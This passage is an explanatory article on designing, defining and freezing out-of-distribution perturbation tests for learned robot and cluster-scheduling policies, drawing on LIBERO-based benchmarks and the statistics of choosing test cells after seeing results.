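# Choosing and freezing out-of-distribution perturbations for testing learned policies

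## What a perturbation test measures and why its design is fixed in advance

In a perturbation test, a tester deliberately changes the conditions under which a controller works and measures the effect on its performance. Most of the controllers considered here are learned policies, which are programs trained to map observations to actions. One such policy turns camera images into movements of a robot arm, and another uses the list of jobs waiting in a computing cluster to decide which runs next. In use, a policy will meet conditions that were absent from its training, so a good score under training conditions does not show how it will behave under others. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, compare perturbation testing to a car crash test, where the experimenter decides when the shock arrives.

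A robot arm is trained to put a bowl on a plate using images from one camera on a tripod beside the bench. If someone knocks the tripod and turns the camera ten degrees to the left, the bowl will appear in a part of the image where it never appeared in training. The gripper may then miss the bowl, even though nothing on the bench has moved.

A perturbation test deliberately reproduces that knock. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting position until the bowl sits on the plate or time runs out. The tester runs, say, 100 episodes with the camera in its old position and 100 with it turned ten degrees, and counts the successes in each set. The turn is the perturbation operator, an exactly defined change to what the policy observes, and the ten degrees are its magnitude. Other operators change the policy's actions, surroundings, starting state or instruction. *A Taxonomy for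 Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a perturbation as a function that takes a base task and returns an altered one.

The perturbation has to be defined exactly because small differences in it can alter the result. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, tested three policies on 1,000 cases each, moving the camera either before the policy's first observation or in mid-task. Both moves fit the description "a knocked camera", but in 84 of the 3,000 combinations of policy and case, the robot succeeded undisturbed and with the early move and failed with the late one.

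On its own, a drop in success is hard to read. If the arm's success rate falls from 90% to 60%, that is poor when another controller on the same bench stays at 85%, and rather good when the other falls to 20%. So the tester measures the policy against a comparator, a second controller that may itself be learned or may be a set of hand-written rules. Write J(A; T, m) for the average score of system A under operator T at magnitude m. The basic quantity is then

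Δ(T, m) = J(A; T, m) − J(B; T, m),

and a positive value favours A. When the score is a cost or a delay, the subtraction runs the other way round. One combination of policy, comparator, operator and magnitude is a cell, and the conclusion that a cell yields under its decision rule ("A is better", "no difference shown") is its verdict.

A tester may also care about how much each system loses. This is compared using a separate quantity, Δ(T, m) − Δ(0), where Δ(0) is the difference with no perturbation. Δ(0) is easy to measure in a simulator. As Fujimoto and colleagues point out, an agent with fixed random seeds in a deterministic environment repeats its behaviour exactly, so a second run without the perturbation shows what would have happened.

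### Vision-language-action policies and LIBERO

Much of the recent evidence comes from vision-language-action policies, robot controllers that take camera images and a written instruction and produce control commands directly. The definition in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) excludes systems that only choose among ready-made skills. Researchers usually test these policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop and kitchen tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for research on robots that learn one task after another, with 130 tasks and 50 human demonstrations of each. An episode succeeds when the objects meet a yes-or-no condition, such as the bowl being on the plate. Researchers working on vision-language-action policies have settled on 40 of the tasks, which *Libra-VLA* (2026) describes as four suites of ten. One suite varies the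 spatial layout, one the objects and one the goal, and the fourth consists of long tasks with several steps.

Several policies now succeed in more than 95% of unperturbed LIBERO episodes, which makes them hard to tell apart. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds seven kinds of perturbation to the same tasks. The table compares two of the tested policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0-fast, on both quantities, calculated from the published success rates. Positive numbers favour OpenVLA-OFT.

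| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | π0-fast (%) | Difference in success (points) | Difference after subtracting the unperturbed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 97.1 | 85.5 | +11.6 | – |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 66.4 | −6.7 | −18.3 |
| Robot starting pose | 37.2 | 24.8 | +12.4 | +0.8 |
| Instruction wording | 81.5 | 63.3 | +18.2 | +6.6 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 73.0 | +12.8 | +1.2 |
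| Background | 92.4 | 67.7 | +24.7 | +13.1 |
| Sensor noise | 76.7 | 75.8 | +0.9 | −10.7 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.3 | +6.8 | −4.8 |

OpenVLA-OFT is ahead under six of the seven perturbations when measured by success rate, but under four when measured by loss. A tester who wanted to recommend π0-fast could do so with accurate numbers by testing only the camera perturbation or by reporting losses under sensor noise.

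### Out-of-distribution is relative to a system

A condition is out-of-distribution for a policy when it lies outside the range that the policy trained on, so the same perturbation can be out-of-distribution for one policy and not for another. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, observe that many large robot datasets hold only one or two outside camera views per scene. For a policy trained on such data, the knocked tripod is new. In their real-robot experiments, Yang and colleagues moved the cameras after every ten demonstrations, and the training data for such a policy may well include a ten-degree turn. When a training set is large, the tester may not know which conditions it contains. Gao and colleagues give this as one reason for describing tests by their distance from a base task instead.

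In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and reward. Whiteson and colleagues proposed in 2011 to train and test such policies on many environments drawn from a distribution. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Packer, Gao and colleagues made the distance from training an explicit part of the test. They created three versions of each of six simulated control tasks. The deterministic version keeps every physical parameter at its default, the random version draws parameters from a range around the default, and the extreme version draws them from intervals on either side of that range. In a task where the policy must hold a pendulum upright, for example, the default pendulum length is 1, the random range is 0.75 to 1.25, and the extreme version uses 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5.

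The interpolation score came from training and testing on the random version. The extrapolation score was the geometric mean of the success rates in three pairings where the test conditions went beyond the training conditions: deterministic to random, deterministic to extreme, and random to extreme. So a pendulum of length 1.2 counted as interpolation for one policy and extrapolation for another, depending on what each had trained on.

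The ranking of the algorithms depended on whether the test measured interpolation or extrapolation. EPOpt-PPO, which was designed for robustness, scored higher than the plainer A2C on interpolation (85.15% to 76.63%) but lower on extrapolation (59.26% to 63.72%). The reversal is only suggestive, because EPOpt-PPO's scores varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.59 points on interpolation and 5.81 on extrapolation. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) found a related problem in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where choosing an algorithm by its training score led to the wrong choice when the aim was performance under changed conditions.

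### Three things people mean by a fair test

If novelty is relative, a complaint that a test was unfair can mean different things. Suppose policy A trained with camera angles within 5 degrees of the standard view, policy B trained with angles up to 30 degrees, and the workshop tripod can slip at most 3 degrees before it hits a stop.

Fairness can mean testing every policy under the same conditions. Both policies then face a 20-degree camera turn, from the same starting states and with the same time limit. This standard is the easiest to check, but the same turn may not disturb every policy equally, because many robots have a second camera on the wrist that a knock to the tripod doesn't affect. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) blanked out the wrist camera for every system, in training and in testing, so that no policy could rely on an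 undisturbed view. As a result, its success rates can't be compared with ordinary LIBERO-Plus results. The wrist camera probably helps a good deal. In the data of Fei and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT had a 59.7% success rate under camera changes, while a version without the wrist view had 16.8%.

A researcher comparing how well training methods generalise will object that 20 degrees is new to A and familiar to B. For that comparison, a fair test uses conditions equally new to each policy, perhaps 10 degrees beyond its training range. A is then tested at 15 degrees and B at 40, so the two no longer perform the same task. Equal novelty is also hard to define when the comparator is a set of hand-written rules, which has no training data, only the conditions under which an engineer tuned it. Two systems can also perform very differently when both are outside their training range. *VersaCamVLA* (2026)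 tested two policies at camera positions that were in neither policy's training data; success fell by 16.00 points for π0.5 and by 0.81 for the paper's own policy.

The workshop's owner has little use for either test, because the tripod cannot turn by 15 degrees, let alone 40. The owner needs to test conditions that matter in use, here a slip of 3 degrees or less. A 3-degree slip is in-distribution for both policies, but testing it is still right for the purchase. If B's broad training helps, it is a legitimate advantage for the owner's purposes, though it confounds the comparison for the researcher interested in methods.

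Researchers can easily drift from one of these standards to another. Packer and colleagues justify their extreme version by how a system will be used, describing it as the edge cases that a deployed system must handle. But they set the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the default parameters would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. This is a sensible way to get a test with some spread in its results, but it ties the magnitudes to the weaknesses of one kind of policy, and they aren't based on measurements of real pendulums or robots.

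### The tester's choices

Before a cell can have a verdict, someone must choose the operator, the magnitude, the comparator, the metric, the starting states, the number of episodes and the rule for excluding episodes. Gao and colleagues complain that robotics papers each propose their own conditions, usually with little explanation of how they were chosen.

The choice of perturbation operator alone can decide which policy ranks first. The robot policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) has the best overall success rate on LIBERO-Plus among the systems it was compared with, 87.8%, but under camera changes it is 14.9 points behind the best competitor. The overall rate pools all episodes, so a larger share of camera episodes would have lowered it. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a policy that scored highest of all fourteen models under sensor noise,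 at 88.1%, but only 9.8% when the camera moved. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), robot policies are in general more sensitive to camera position and starting state than to lighting and background, so a tester can make a test easier by changing the lighting and leaving the camera in place. No single operator is the harshest for every policy. In *LIBERO-MAX*, moving the target object reduced performance the most for 11 of 14 policies, but a camera shift did so for one and sensor noise for two.

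Less obvious choices, such as when to stop testing, can also bias the result. A tester who keeps adding episodes until the preferred policy is ahead will eventually see it ahead, even if the two policies are equally good. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) show in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that giving two learning agents the same number of episodes can favour one of them, because it may spend thousands of steps exploring in its first episode and then look like the faster learner. They also urge caution about discarding outliers. Animal researchers commonly exclude rats that perform badly after several tries and can attribute the failure to known genes, but a tester has no comparable justification for dropping a robot's worst episodes.

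### What choosing afterwards does to the result

These choices would do little harm if they were made before seeing the results, but making them afterwards can make one policy appear better than another that is equally good. A short calculation gives the size of this effect.

Suppose two policies each succeed in 70% of episodes, whatever the perturbation. A tester tries five operators at four magnitudes, which makes 20 cells, and runs 100 fresh episodes per policy in every cell. The variance of one policy's observed success rate in a cell is 0.7 × 0.3 / 100 = 0.0021. The difference between two independent rates has twice that variance, 0.0042, so its standard error is √0.0042, or about 6.5 percentage points. The true difference is zero in all 20 cells, but the observed differences scatter around zero with that standard error.

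The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 6.5 points, that is about 12 points. A tester who picks the cell that most favors policy A after seeing the results can therefore expect to report something like 76% against 64%. If the same cell were run again with new episodes, the expected difference would be zero.

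Running a significance test on the chosen cell does not fix this. A passes a one-sided test at the 5% level when its lead exceeds 1.645 standard errors, about 10.7 points. This happens by luck 5% of the time in a cell named beforehand. The chance that it happens in none of 20 independent cells is 0.95 to the power of 20, about 36%, so the chance that A passes in at least one is about 64%. If the tester would also report a win for B, the chance of at least one reportable win rises to about 88%.

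Increasing the number of episodes to 1,000 per policy in each cell shrinks the largest spurious lead to around 4 points, but the 64% stays the same because the test's threshold shrinks in proportion.

Real cells are not independent. Results at neighbouring magnitudes of one operator, run from the same starting states, tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the 64% somewhat. But the calculation also assumes that the tester chooses only among cells, and a second metric, a second comparator or a flexible rule about exclusions would raise the figure. An honest tester can make this mistake by deciding, after looking at the data, that the 20-degree camera turn was the most interesting condition all along.

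The remedy is to make these choices before anyone can know which policy they favour. Freezing means fixing the operators, magnitudes, random draws and decision rules before anyone sees results. Pre-registration is a dated record of the frozen plan and its predictions, made before the data exist. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) pre-registered a plan for testing three learned cluster controllers, including the statistical test and the rule for rejecting a prediction.

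In the example, the tester would name one operator and one anchor, the single magnitude at which the main comparison takes place, in a frozen plan, and the chance of a false win would return to 5%. The tester could instead test all 20 cells at a stricter threshold, 0.25% instead of 5%, which keeps the overall chance of a false win for A just under 5% but makes each test less sensitive. A would then need a lead of about 18 points to win a cell. If A really were 10 points better, at 75% against 65%, the single test at the anchor would detect the difference a little under half the time, while the stricter test would detect it in any given cell about one time in ten. The 19 cells away from the anchor are still worth running and publishing, labelled as exploration. A large difference in one of them is a good reason to make that cell the anchor of the next test, with new episodes.

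## Defining the perturbation operator

A perturbation operator can be frozen only if it is fully defined. "Turn the camera ten degrees" is incomplete because the tester could still choose between panning and tilting after seeing the results. A good definition is exact enough that two people who implement it separately would produce the same episodes.

### Where an operator can act

A controller works in a loop. At step t the world is in a state s_t, which includes the arm's joint angles and every object's position. Sensors turn the state into an observation o_t. The policy π takes the observation and the instruction ℓ and outputs an action, a_t = π(o_t, ℓ). Physics then produces the next state, s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t; θ), where θ stands for parameters such as gravity and friction. A perturbation operator replaces one of these quantities with an altered version, marked below with a prime.

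*Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) sorts its disturbances into observation, action and environment. Robot benchmarks usually need to split the environment group further, because a change of gravity, a new starting pose and a rearranged table are different faults. The formulas below for gain, frame rotation and table height come from *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that keeps every LIBERO task unchanged and perturbs only the robot's hardware and setup.

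| Where it acts | Operator | Formula | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Lag | o′_t = o_{t−k}, or o_0 while t < k | k, in control steps |
| Observation | Additive noise | o′_t = o_t + ε_t, with ε_t drawn from N(0, σ²I) | σ, in the sensor's units |
| Action | Delay | a′_t = a_{t−k}, or a stated default while t < k | k, in control steps |
| Action | Actuation gain | a′_t = clip((1 + g)·a_t, −1, 1) | g, as a fraction |
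| Action | Frame rotation | a′_t = R(v)·a_t, a rotation about the vertical | v, in degrees |
| Dynamics | Scaled parameter | θ′ = c·θ | c, a ratio |
| Starting state | Offset | s′_0 = s_0 + δ | δ, in centimetres or degrees |
| Task layout | Table height | z′ = z + d for the table and every loose object | d, in centimetres |
| Instruction | Rewording | ℓ′ = r(ℓ), with r a fixed list of paraphrases | the entry used |

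The same scheme covers a computing cluster. There θ includes the rate at which jobs arrive, so c = 2 doubles the load.

An observation lag and an action delay can have the same effect. If a deterministic policy has no memory and all its inputs are k steps old, its action at step t is π(o_{t−k}, ℓ), which is also what an action delay of k steps would deliver. The two differ when only some inputs are late. If a robot's images lag by five steps while its joint readings stay current, the policy receives an image and a pose from different times, which an action delay never causes.

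Cui and colleagues also divide operators by whether they change the camera images when the arm and the objects stay put. Moving the camera changes the images, but a gain error affects the policy only through the arm's later movements.

### What a complete definition fixes

The formula is only part of a definition. Each item below can change the score while the operator's name stays the same.

- The target is the exact signal that changes. Many robots have two cameras, and "the arm's pose" can mean the numbers that the policy receives or the ones that the motor controller uses.
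- Units need a time base as well as a number. A lag of eight steps is 400 milliseconds for a robot controlled 20 times a second and 80 milliseconds for one controlled 100 times a second.
- Onset and duration say when the change begins and ends. In the tests of Goh and colleagues, a velocity kick lasts an instant while a change of gravity persists.
- The random draw needs a distribution, a seed and a rule for when to draw again. Noise redrawn at every step partly averages out, but a single draw held for the whole episode acts as a constant bias. Signs matter too. Cui and colleagues made the robot's gripper pads up to 25% larger or smaller. When they replayed human demonstrations, shrunken pads kept at least 89% of the normal success rate, while the largest pads brought it down to between 37% and 72%. An average over both signs mixes a nearly harmless change with a harmful one.
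- Clipping sets what happens at the limits of the hardware. With a gain of +50%, a command of 0.8 becomes 1.2 and the clip cuts it to 1, so the real increase is 25%. With a gain of −50% the same command becomes 0.4, the full halving.
- The order of composition matters when two operators act together. Take the command (1, 0), a rotation of 45 degrees and a clipped gain of +50%. Rotating first gives (0.71, 0.71), which the gain and the clip turn into (1, 1). Applying the gain first leaves (1, 0) after the clip, and the rotation gives (0.71, 0.71). The first movement is 41% longer.
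- The definition must say which systems receive the change, and in what form. Most policies in the tests of Cui and colleagues output small displacements, but one, X-VLA, outputs absolute target poses. They wrote a second version of the frame rotation for it and checked that both versions moved the arm along the same path. A hand-written comparator that reads object positions straight from the simulator would escape every camera operator.
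- Invalid actions need a rule. A delayed scheduling decision may send a job to a machine that has filled up in the meantime. The test software could skip the action, repeat the last valid one or request a new one, and these choices can give different scores. Khilji and colleagues needed a stale-action rule of this kind for DeepRM, a learned job scheduler.

The tester should also check that the code applies the perturbation as defined. Only two of the four LIBERO suites support changing the table height. In the others, the simulator would ignore the shift and record a normal episode as a perturbed one. Cui and colleagues made their software stop with an error in that case.

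### Small differences that change the result

In the clearest example, Cui and colleagues added random errors to the position and orientation of the robot's hand as reported to the policy. With position noise of 1 cm, the third of their five severity levels, eight policies had an average success rate of 0.931, compared with 0.932 without noise. This small difference may not mean that the policies tolerate bad pose readings.

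They then added the same noise to the motor controller's own pose estimate, testing one policy (OpenVLA-OFT) on one suite with 100 episodes at each magnitude.

| Position noise | Success, noise in the policy's input | Success, noise in the controller's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 0.982 | 0.990 |
| 5 mm | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| 1 cm | 0.972 | 0.890 |
| 2 cm | 0.960 | 0.470 |

In the first version, the controller reads the true joint values, so the arm still moves correctly, and the policy can find the hand in the camera images. In the second version, the arm goes to the wrong place. A real fault in a joint sensor would disturb the joint values that both the policy and the controller read, and Cui and colleagues accept that their standard operator understates such a fault. With 100 episodes, a rate of 0.470 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the drop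 at 2 cm. Other policies may respond differently.

The average of 0.931 also hides differences between the policies. Two of the eight, NORA and MolmoAct, do not take the pose as an input, so the noise could not affect them and their scores do not measure robustness. X-VLA does use the pose, and its success rate fell from 0.976 to 0.777 at the largest noise, 5 cm.

Camera changes have the same problem. In the workshop example, ten degrees could mean that the camera turns on its tripod, or that someone carries the tripod ten degrees around the bench and aims it at the workspace again. Cui and colleagues tested similar versions of both. Their turn spreads the ten degrees over pitch, yaw and roll, about 5.8 degrees each, and their move around the bench also changes the distance by about 10%. Averaged over the four suites, their published success rates for OpenVLA-OFT are 76% after the turn and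 85% after the move. For X-VLA, they are 20% and 51%.

Changing how a perturbation is defined can even reverse a ranking. Robot policies often plan a chunk of several actions and execute some or all of them before taking a new observation. OpenVLA-OFT executes eight actions per observation, and π0.5 executes five of the ten it plans. LIBERO normally runs at 20 control steps a second. Cui and colleagues ran it at other rates, including 100, and compared three rules for setting the episode's time limit and how often the policy receives an observation. The table gives success at 100 steps a second as a fraction of each policy's unperturbed success.

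| Rule | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit in seconds, usual number of actions per look | 0.707 | 0.929 |
| Time limit in steps, usual number of actions per look | 0.034 | 0.036 |
| Time limit in seconds, new look after a fixed time or at the end of the chunk | 0.707 | 0.490 |

Under the second rule, episodes end after a fifth of the usual time and almost none succeed. At this rate, the third rule changes nothing for OpenVLA-OFT, which already executes whole chunks, but it makes π0.5 execute ten actions per observation instead of five. π0.5 beats OpenVLA-OFT under the first rule and loses to it under the third, yet a report could describe either test as "control rate raised to 100 Hz". Cui and colleagues use the first rule for their scores and the other two only to diagnose failures.

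### A tag in the instruction

An operator can also change something the tester didn't mean to change. For example, if the software that generates a camera test tags each altered task with the perturbation's name, and the tag ends up in the instruction, the test changes the text as well as the camera position. In *SimpleMemVLA*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) used only each benchmark's own task strings as instructions, so that no method had a specially tuned prompt. That rule is sound, but it would also keep any tag that a benchmark had left in those strings.

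Most simply, the score measures two operators at once. The tag won't hurt a policy that ignores most of its instruction, but those few meaningless words may cause a policy that depends on the exact wording to fail. Such sensitivity is common enough to matter. Yin and colleagues' policy succeeds in 97.5% of ordinary LIBERO episodes but in 68.6% of the LIBERO-Plus episodes with altered instructions. An appended tag may well do less damage than a reworded sentence, but a tester who sees a poor camera score can't tell how much of the failure the camera change caused.

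The tag could also help a policy. If its training data contain perturbed scenes with the same tags, the policy can learn to associate a tag with the right correction, such as reaching further to the left when the text marks a certain camera position. Its test score would rise, but it would have no tag to rely on when someone knocks the camera tripod in a workshop. The tags would also favour policies trained on the benchmark's own data over those that first encounter the tags in the test.

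Running a set of episodes for each of the four combinations of camera (moved or unmoved) and tag (present or absent) would separate these effects. If the tag lowers success when the camera is in its normal place, the text alone hurts performance. If it raises success when the camera has moved, the policy is probably using it as a cue. The safer design gives the policy the original instruction and stores the perturbation's name in a file the policy never receives. Cui and colleagues likewise give the policy no information about the fault.

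### Why recorded frames are not enough

A tester can save time by applying an operator to recorded images instead of running a robot. The tester alters each image, feeds it to the policy and measures how far the output is from the demonstrator's action, which takes minutes for a thousand frames.

*FlowScope* (Han, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared four surgical-robot policies that differed only in their pretraining. The study applied 12 image perturbations, including brightness changes, blur, noise and a square covering 15% of the picture, to 400 frames from demonstrations that the policies had not trained on. The average error in predicted position rose by 0.19 to 0.30 mm.

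These increases in error did not correspond to success rates on the real robot. Error rose by 0.20 mm for a policy without pretraining and by 0.19 mm for the policy pretrained to predict how points move in surgical video. On the robot, the policy without pretraining picked up a needle within three attempts in 54% of 50 trials, and the pretrained policy did so in 90%. The policy with the largest increase, 0.30 mm, ranked second of four in a smaller comparison, succeeding in 80% of 20 trials.

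Han and colleagues attribute this to feedback. On the robot, a policy runs in closed loop, so each action changes the next image, and the differences between the policies appear only under these conditions. Recorded frames show only situations that the demonstrator reached. If a policy misses the needle, its next image shows a missed needle, which the demonstrations rarely contain, and the policy has to recover.

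Their figures show that nearly equal errors on recorded frames can go with very different success rates, but not how well the offline test would predict success under blur or noise, because the robot trials did not include the 12 image perturbations. More basically, an offline test cannot detect the effect of operators on actions or dynamics, because they don't change a recorded frame. When Cui and colleagues rotated the direction of every command by 25 degrees, the first image of each episode was unchanged, and an offline test would have found no effect. In closed loop, the average success rate of eight policies fell from 0.932 to 0.279.

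Recorded frames are still useful for checking whether a policy uses a perturbed input. Cui and colleagues compared the first action with and without pose noise and found that 1 cm of noise changed OpenVLA-OFT's action by about 2% of its typical size, which helps explain why the noise had so little effect.

### Crashes and missing tasks

A perturbation can crash the simulator as well as make the policy fail. For example, a strong force may push two objects into each other until the physics calculation fails. The episode then has no result, and dropping it can bias a comparison between controllers, because one may cause more crashes than another.

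Suppose policy A succeeds in 60 of 100 episodes and crashes the simulator in 10, while policy B succeeds in 62 of 100 and crashes it in 2. If the tester counts crashes as failures, B has the higher success rate, 62% to 60%. If the tester drops the crashed episodes, A has the higher rate, 67% (60 of 90) to 63% (62 of 98). Without knowing how the crashed episodes would have ended, the tester can say only that A's rate lies between 60% and 70% and B's between 62% and 64%.

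A disturbed test can also omit whole tasks. Goh and colleagues tested 103 tasks without disturbances and 102 with them. One task hardly affects an average over a hundred, but they report four groups of tasks separately, and in a small group it could matter. On the robot-manipulation group ManiSkill2, one of their baselines succeeded more often with disturbances (63%) than without (48%). Losing a hard task from a small group would produce such a rise, although the confidence intervals are so wide that chance could also explain it. Computing both scores over the same tasks would rule out a missing task as the cause.

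A software fault can also look like a policy failure. In early runs by Cui and colleagues, MolmoAct had no successes in 48 combinations of task and condition because the connection to the policy had dropped. They set those results aside and reran the episodes. Rerunning is the best remedy when the fault can be repaired, provided that the tester uses the same starting state and random draw and checks every system's results for such faults, not only the disappointing ones. If the fault can't be repaired, the tester can either drop the affected episodes for every system and publish a list of them, or count them as failures, and should state the choice in the plan.

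Cui and colleagues also tried excluding conditions that seemed impossible. They ran a scripted controller on the tasks under changes of control rate, base position and table height, planning to drop the conditions in which it did badly. This test ruled out 30 sets of episodes, but at least one of the tested policies could solve 29 of them reasonably often. Dropping the 30 sets had raised the average scores of four policies by 0.007 to 0.016, with larger gains for the less robust policies, and had reversed the order of π0 and π0.5 under changes of table height. They now count every episode, including the 5% of camera episodes in which a perturbed camera rarely or never shows an object needed for the goal. They publish a list of those camera episodes.

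### Choosing operators that cover the expected faults

It is better to start from the faults that the deployed system is likely to meet, and then identify where each one acts in the control loop. Repair records and the people who run the machines can help identify these faults. For example, a knocked camera tripod changes the observation, a worn motor changes the action, and a new workbench changes the layout. A tester who starts from the operators that are easiest to implement in the simulator will mostly test image changes, such as brightness and camera angle.

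Cui and colleagues found that none of five earlier benchmarks, including LIBERO-Plus, had varied the calibration between camera and arm, the actuation gain, the control rate, the wrist camera or the reported pose. These gaps matter because success under one operator is a poor predictor of success under another. X-VLA's average success rate is 0.968 when its commands are rotated and 0.295 when the scene camera moves. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus perturbations beats the original by 20 points in that camera test, but the two differ by at most 2 points on every operator that does not change the scene camera.

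Whether to include a fault can depend on what the test is for. In a pilot run, Cui and colleagues delayed the robot's commands by up to eight steps. At the longest delay, 400 milliseconds, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97% to 1%, the worst result of any fault they measured. They left delay out of the final score because an engineer can fix the problem without changing the policy, by making the surrounding software wait for the arm to settle before planning again. This is a reasonable argument when comparing policies, but a buyer whose robot will run with the ordinary software still faces the delay. Waiting also works only because nothing in a LIBERO scene moves by itself, whereas an object on a conveyor belt would move away while the arm settled. The buyer should keep delay in the test and test each policy together with the software that will run it.

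The last choice is whether to apply operators singly or together. Goh and colleagues report results with all five of their disturbances acting at once, which is a demanding test but doesn't show which disturbance caused a failure. Cui and colleagues apply one operator at a time, so their results don't show whether two mild faults are harmful together. Testing every pair of their 11 operators would add 55 combinations, and more if each operator were tested at several magnitudes. A practical plan is to test each expected fault alone, then add the few combinations of faults that share a cause, such as a blow to the bench that moves both the camera and the base of the arm.

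## Setting the magnitudes

Even an exactly defined operator needs a magnitude, and that choice can determine which policy scores higher. In Cui and colleagues' tests, one operator twists the robot's wrist camera and slides it along its bracket. With a twist of 2 degrees and a slide of 5 mm, π0.5 succeeded in 94% of episodes and NORA in 84%. With 15 degrees and 30 mm, π0.5 fell to 19%, while NORA stayed at 84% because NORA does not use the wrist camera. The ranking reverses somewhere between 4 and 8 degrees, so a buyer choosing between the two policies needs to know how far a wrist camera slips in practice.

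### Where a magnitude can come from

A buyer can best set the magnitudes by measuring conditions where the policy will work. The workshop's owner could record the tripod's angle every morning and set the anchor at the angle it exceeds on one day in twenty. Khilji and colleagues based the anchors of their scheduler tests on telemetry. Short records provide little information about rare events, however. If the owner records 60 mornings, the chance that they include none of the worst 1% of days is 0.99 to the power of 60, or about 55%. The owner must also choose between standards such as one day in twenty and one in a hundred, and past records may not apply to a new bench.

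Physical tolerances are available before anyone has run the robot. The workshop's tripod stops at 3 degrees, and a data sheet may guarantee a motor's gain to within 5%. But deviations as large as the maker allows may be rare in use, and worn parts can exceed the tolerance. The physical size of a perturbation is also a poor guide to how much it harms a policy's performance. The largest gripper pads that Cui and colleagues tested narrow the hand's 79 mm opening by only 2 mm. With those pads, no policy succeeded in more than 2 of its 22 episodes on one task, which was to put a mug in a microwave and close the door.

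A tester can also choose the magnitude by its effect on a reference quantity, such as how far the arm strays from its normal path. The tester can then measure faults as different as a weak motor and a late command in the same unit, millimetres. But two faults with the same effect on the path may have different effects on success.

Another approach is to increase the perturbation until a reference policy fails about half the time. The magnitude then depends on that policy's weaknesses, just as the ranges Packer and colleagues set by hand depended on the weaknesses of one kind of policy. Difficulty levels derived from model results can even favour one of the systems being compared.

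Finally, the tester can copy a magnitude from an earlier paper. This makes the two sets of results comparable, but the original number may have had little justification.

### A conventional noise budget

Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, tested simulated walking robots while an adversary altered the readings that the policy received. The adversary could change every reading, but none by more than ε. If s is the true state and ŝ the altered one, then

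max over i of |s_i − ŝ_i| ≤ ε.

This limit is called the perturbation budget. It was 0.075 for the one-legged Hopper, 0.05 for the two-legged Walker2d and 0.075 for Humanoid. It applied to normalised readings. Normalising usually means subtracting a reading's average and dividing by its standard deviation, and on that scale 0.075 is 7.5% of a standard deviation. If each policy normalises with statistics from its own training, the same budget can correspond to different physical errors in different policies.

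Where Zhang and colleagues introduce the budgets, they define the limit and its scale but don't explain why Walker2d's budget is a third smaller than Hopper's. The follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), keeps both values and adds a budget of 0.15 for two more robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. It justifies the budgets only by saying they were "set similarly" to those of 2020, although 0.15 is twice Hopper's budget.

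The follow-up shows that the harm from a perturbation depends on how it is chosen as well as on its budget. At a budget of 0.15, random noise reduced the average reward of an ordinary Ant policy from 5,687 to 5,261. An adversary trained to find the most harmful changes within the same budget reduced it to −872, and the robot moved backwards. A budget copied from an adversarial test is therefore a poor guide to the effect of ordinary sensor noise.

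The size of the budget also affects which policy ranks higher. On HalfCheetah, the ordinary policy scored 7,117 without disturbance, and a policy trained to resist noise scored 3,632. Under the strongest attack at a budget of 0.15, the ordinary policy scored −660 and the noise-trained policy 3,028. If the scores change smoothly, the two policies tie at some smaller budget. Whether realistic noise is above or below that budget matters more to a buyer than the result at 0.15.

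Researchers have copied ranges for physical parameters in the same way. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) presents the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, a benchmark of six simulated control tasks. The benchmark uses uncertainty sets, which are ranges of masses, friction or external forces within which a policy should keep working. The paper bases these sets on the experiments in two earlier papers, and for masses and friction it tests policies on an even grid across each range.

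Some of the ranges look odd beside the robots' normal values. Ant's torso has a mass of 0.33 and a range of 0.1 to 3.0, so about 92% of the range is above the normal mass, reaching about nine times that mass. Hopper's torso has a mass of 3.53 but the same range, so the grid never includes its normal mass. The forces run from −3 to 3 for every robot, although HumanoidStandup's torso is 25 times as heavy as Ant's.

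The suite reports both the worst score on the grid and the average, and both depend on the ranges. Moving the edge of a range can change the worst score, and the average changes with how much of the range lies far from normal. On a scale where ordinary training scores 0 and the strongest robust method scores 1, an older robust method called RARL scored 0.33 in the worst case and −0.30 on average. Both figures varied by about 0.7 between runs, so the contrast is only suggestive. Sharing the ranges lets researchers compare results, but it doesn't make the ranges realistic.

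### One severity scale for unlike perturbations

Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, tried to put several kinds of perturbation on one scale. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CTRL, changes the camera, lighting, robot starting pose, image quality, actuation and instruction wording. All but the wording have numerical parameters. The offset Δp_i of each parameter is divided by a fixed unit σ_i, and the severity r is the length of the resulting vector:

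u_i = Δp_i / σ_i,  r = √(u_1² + u_2² + … + u_n²).

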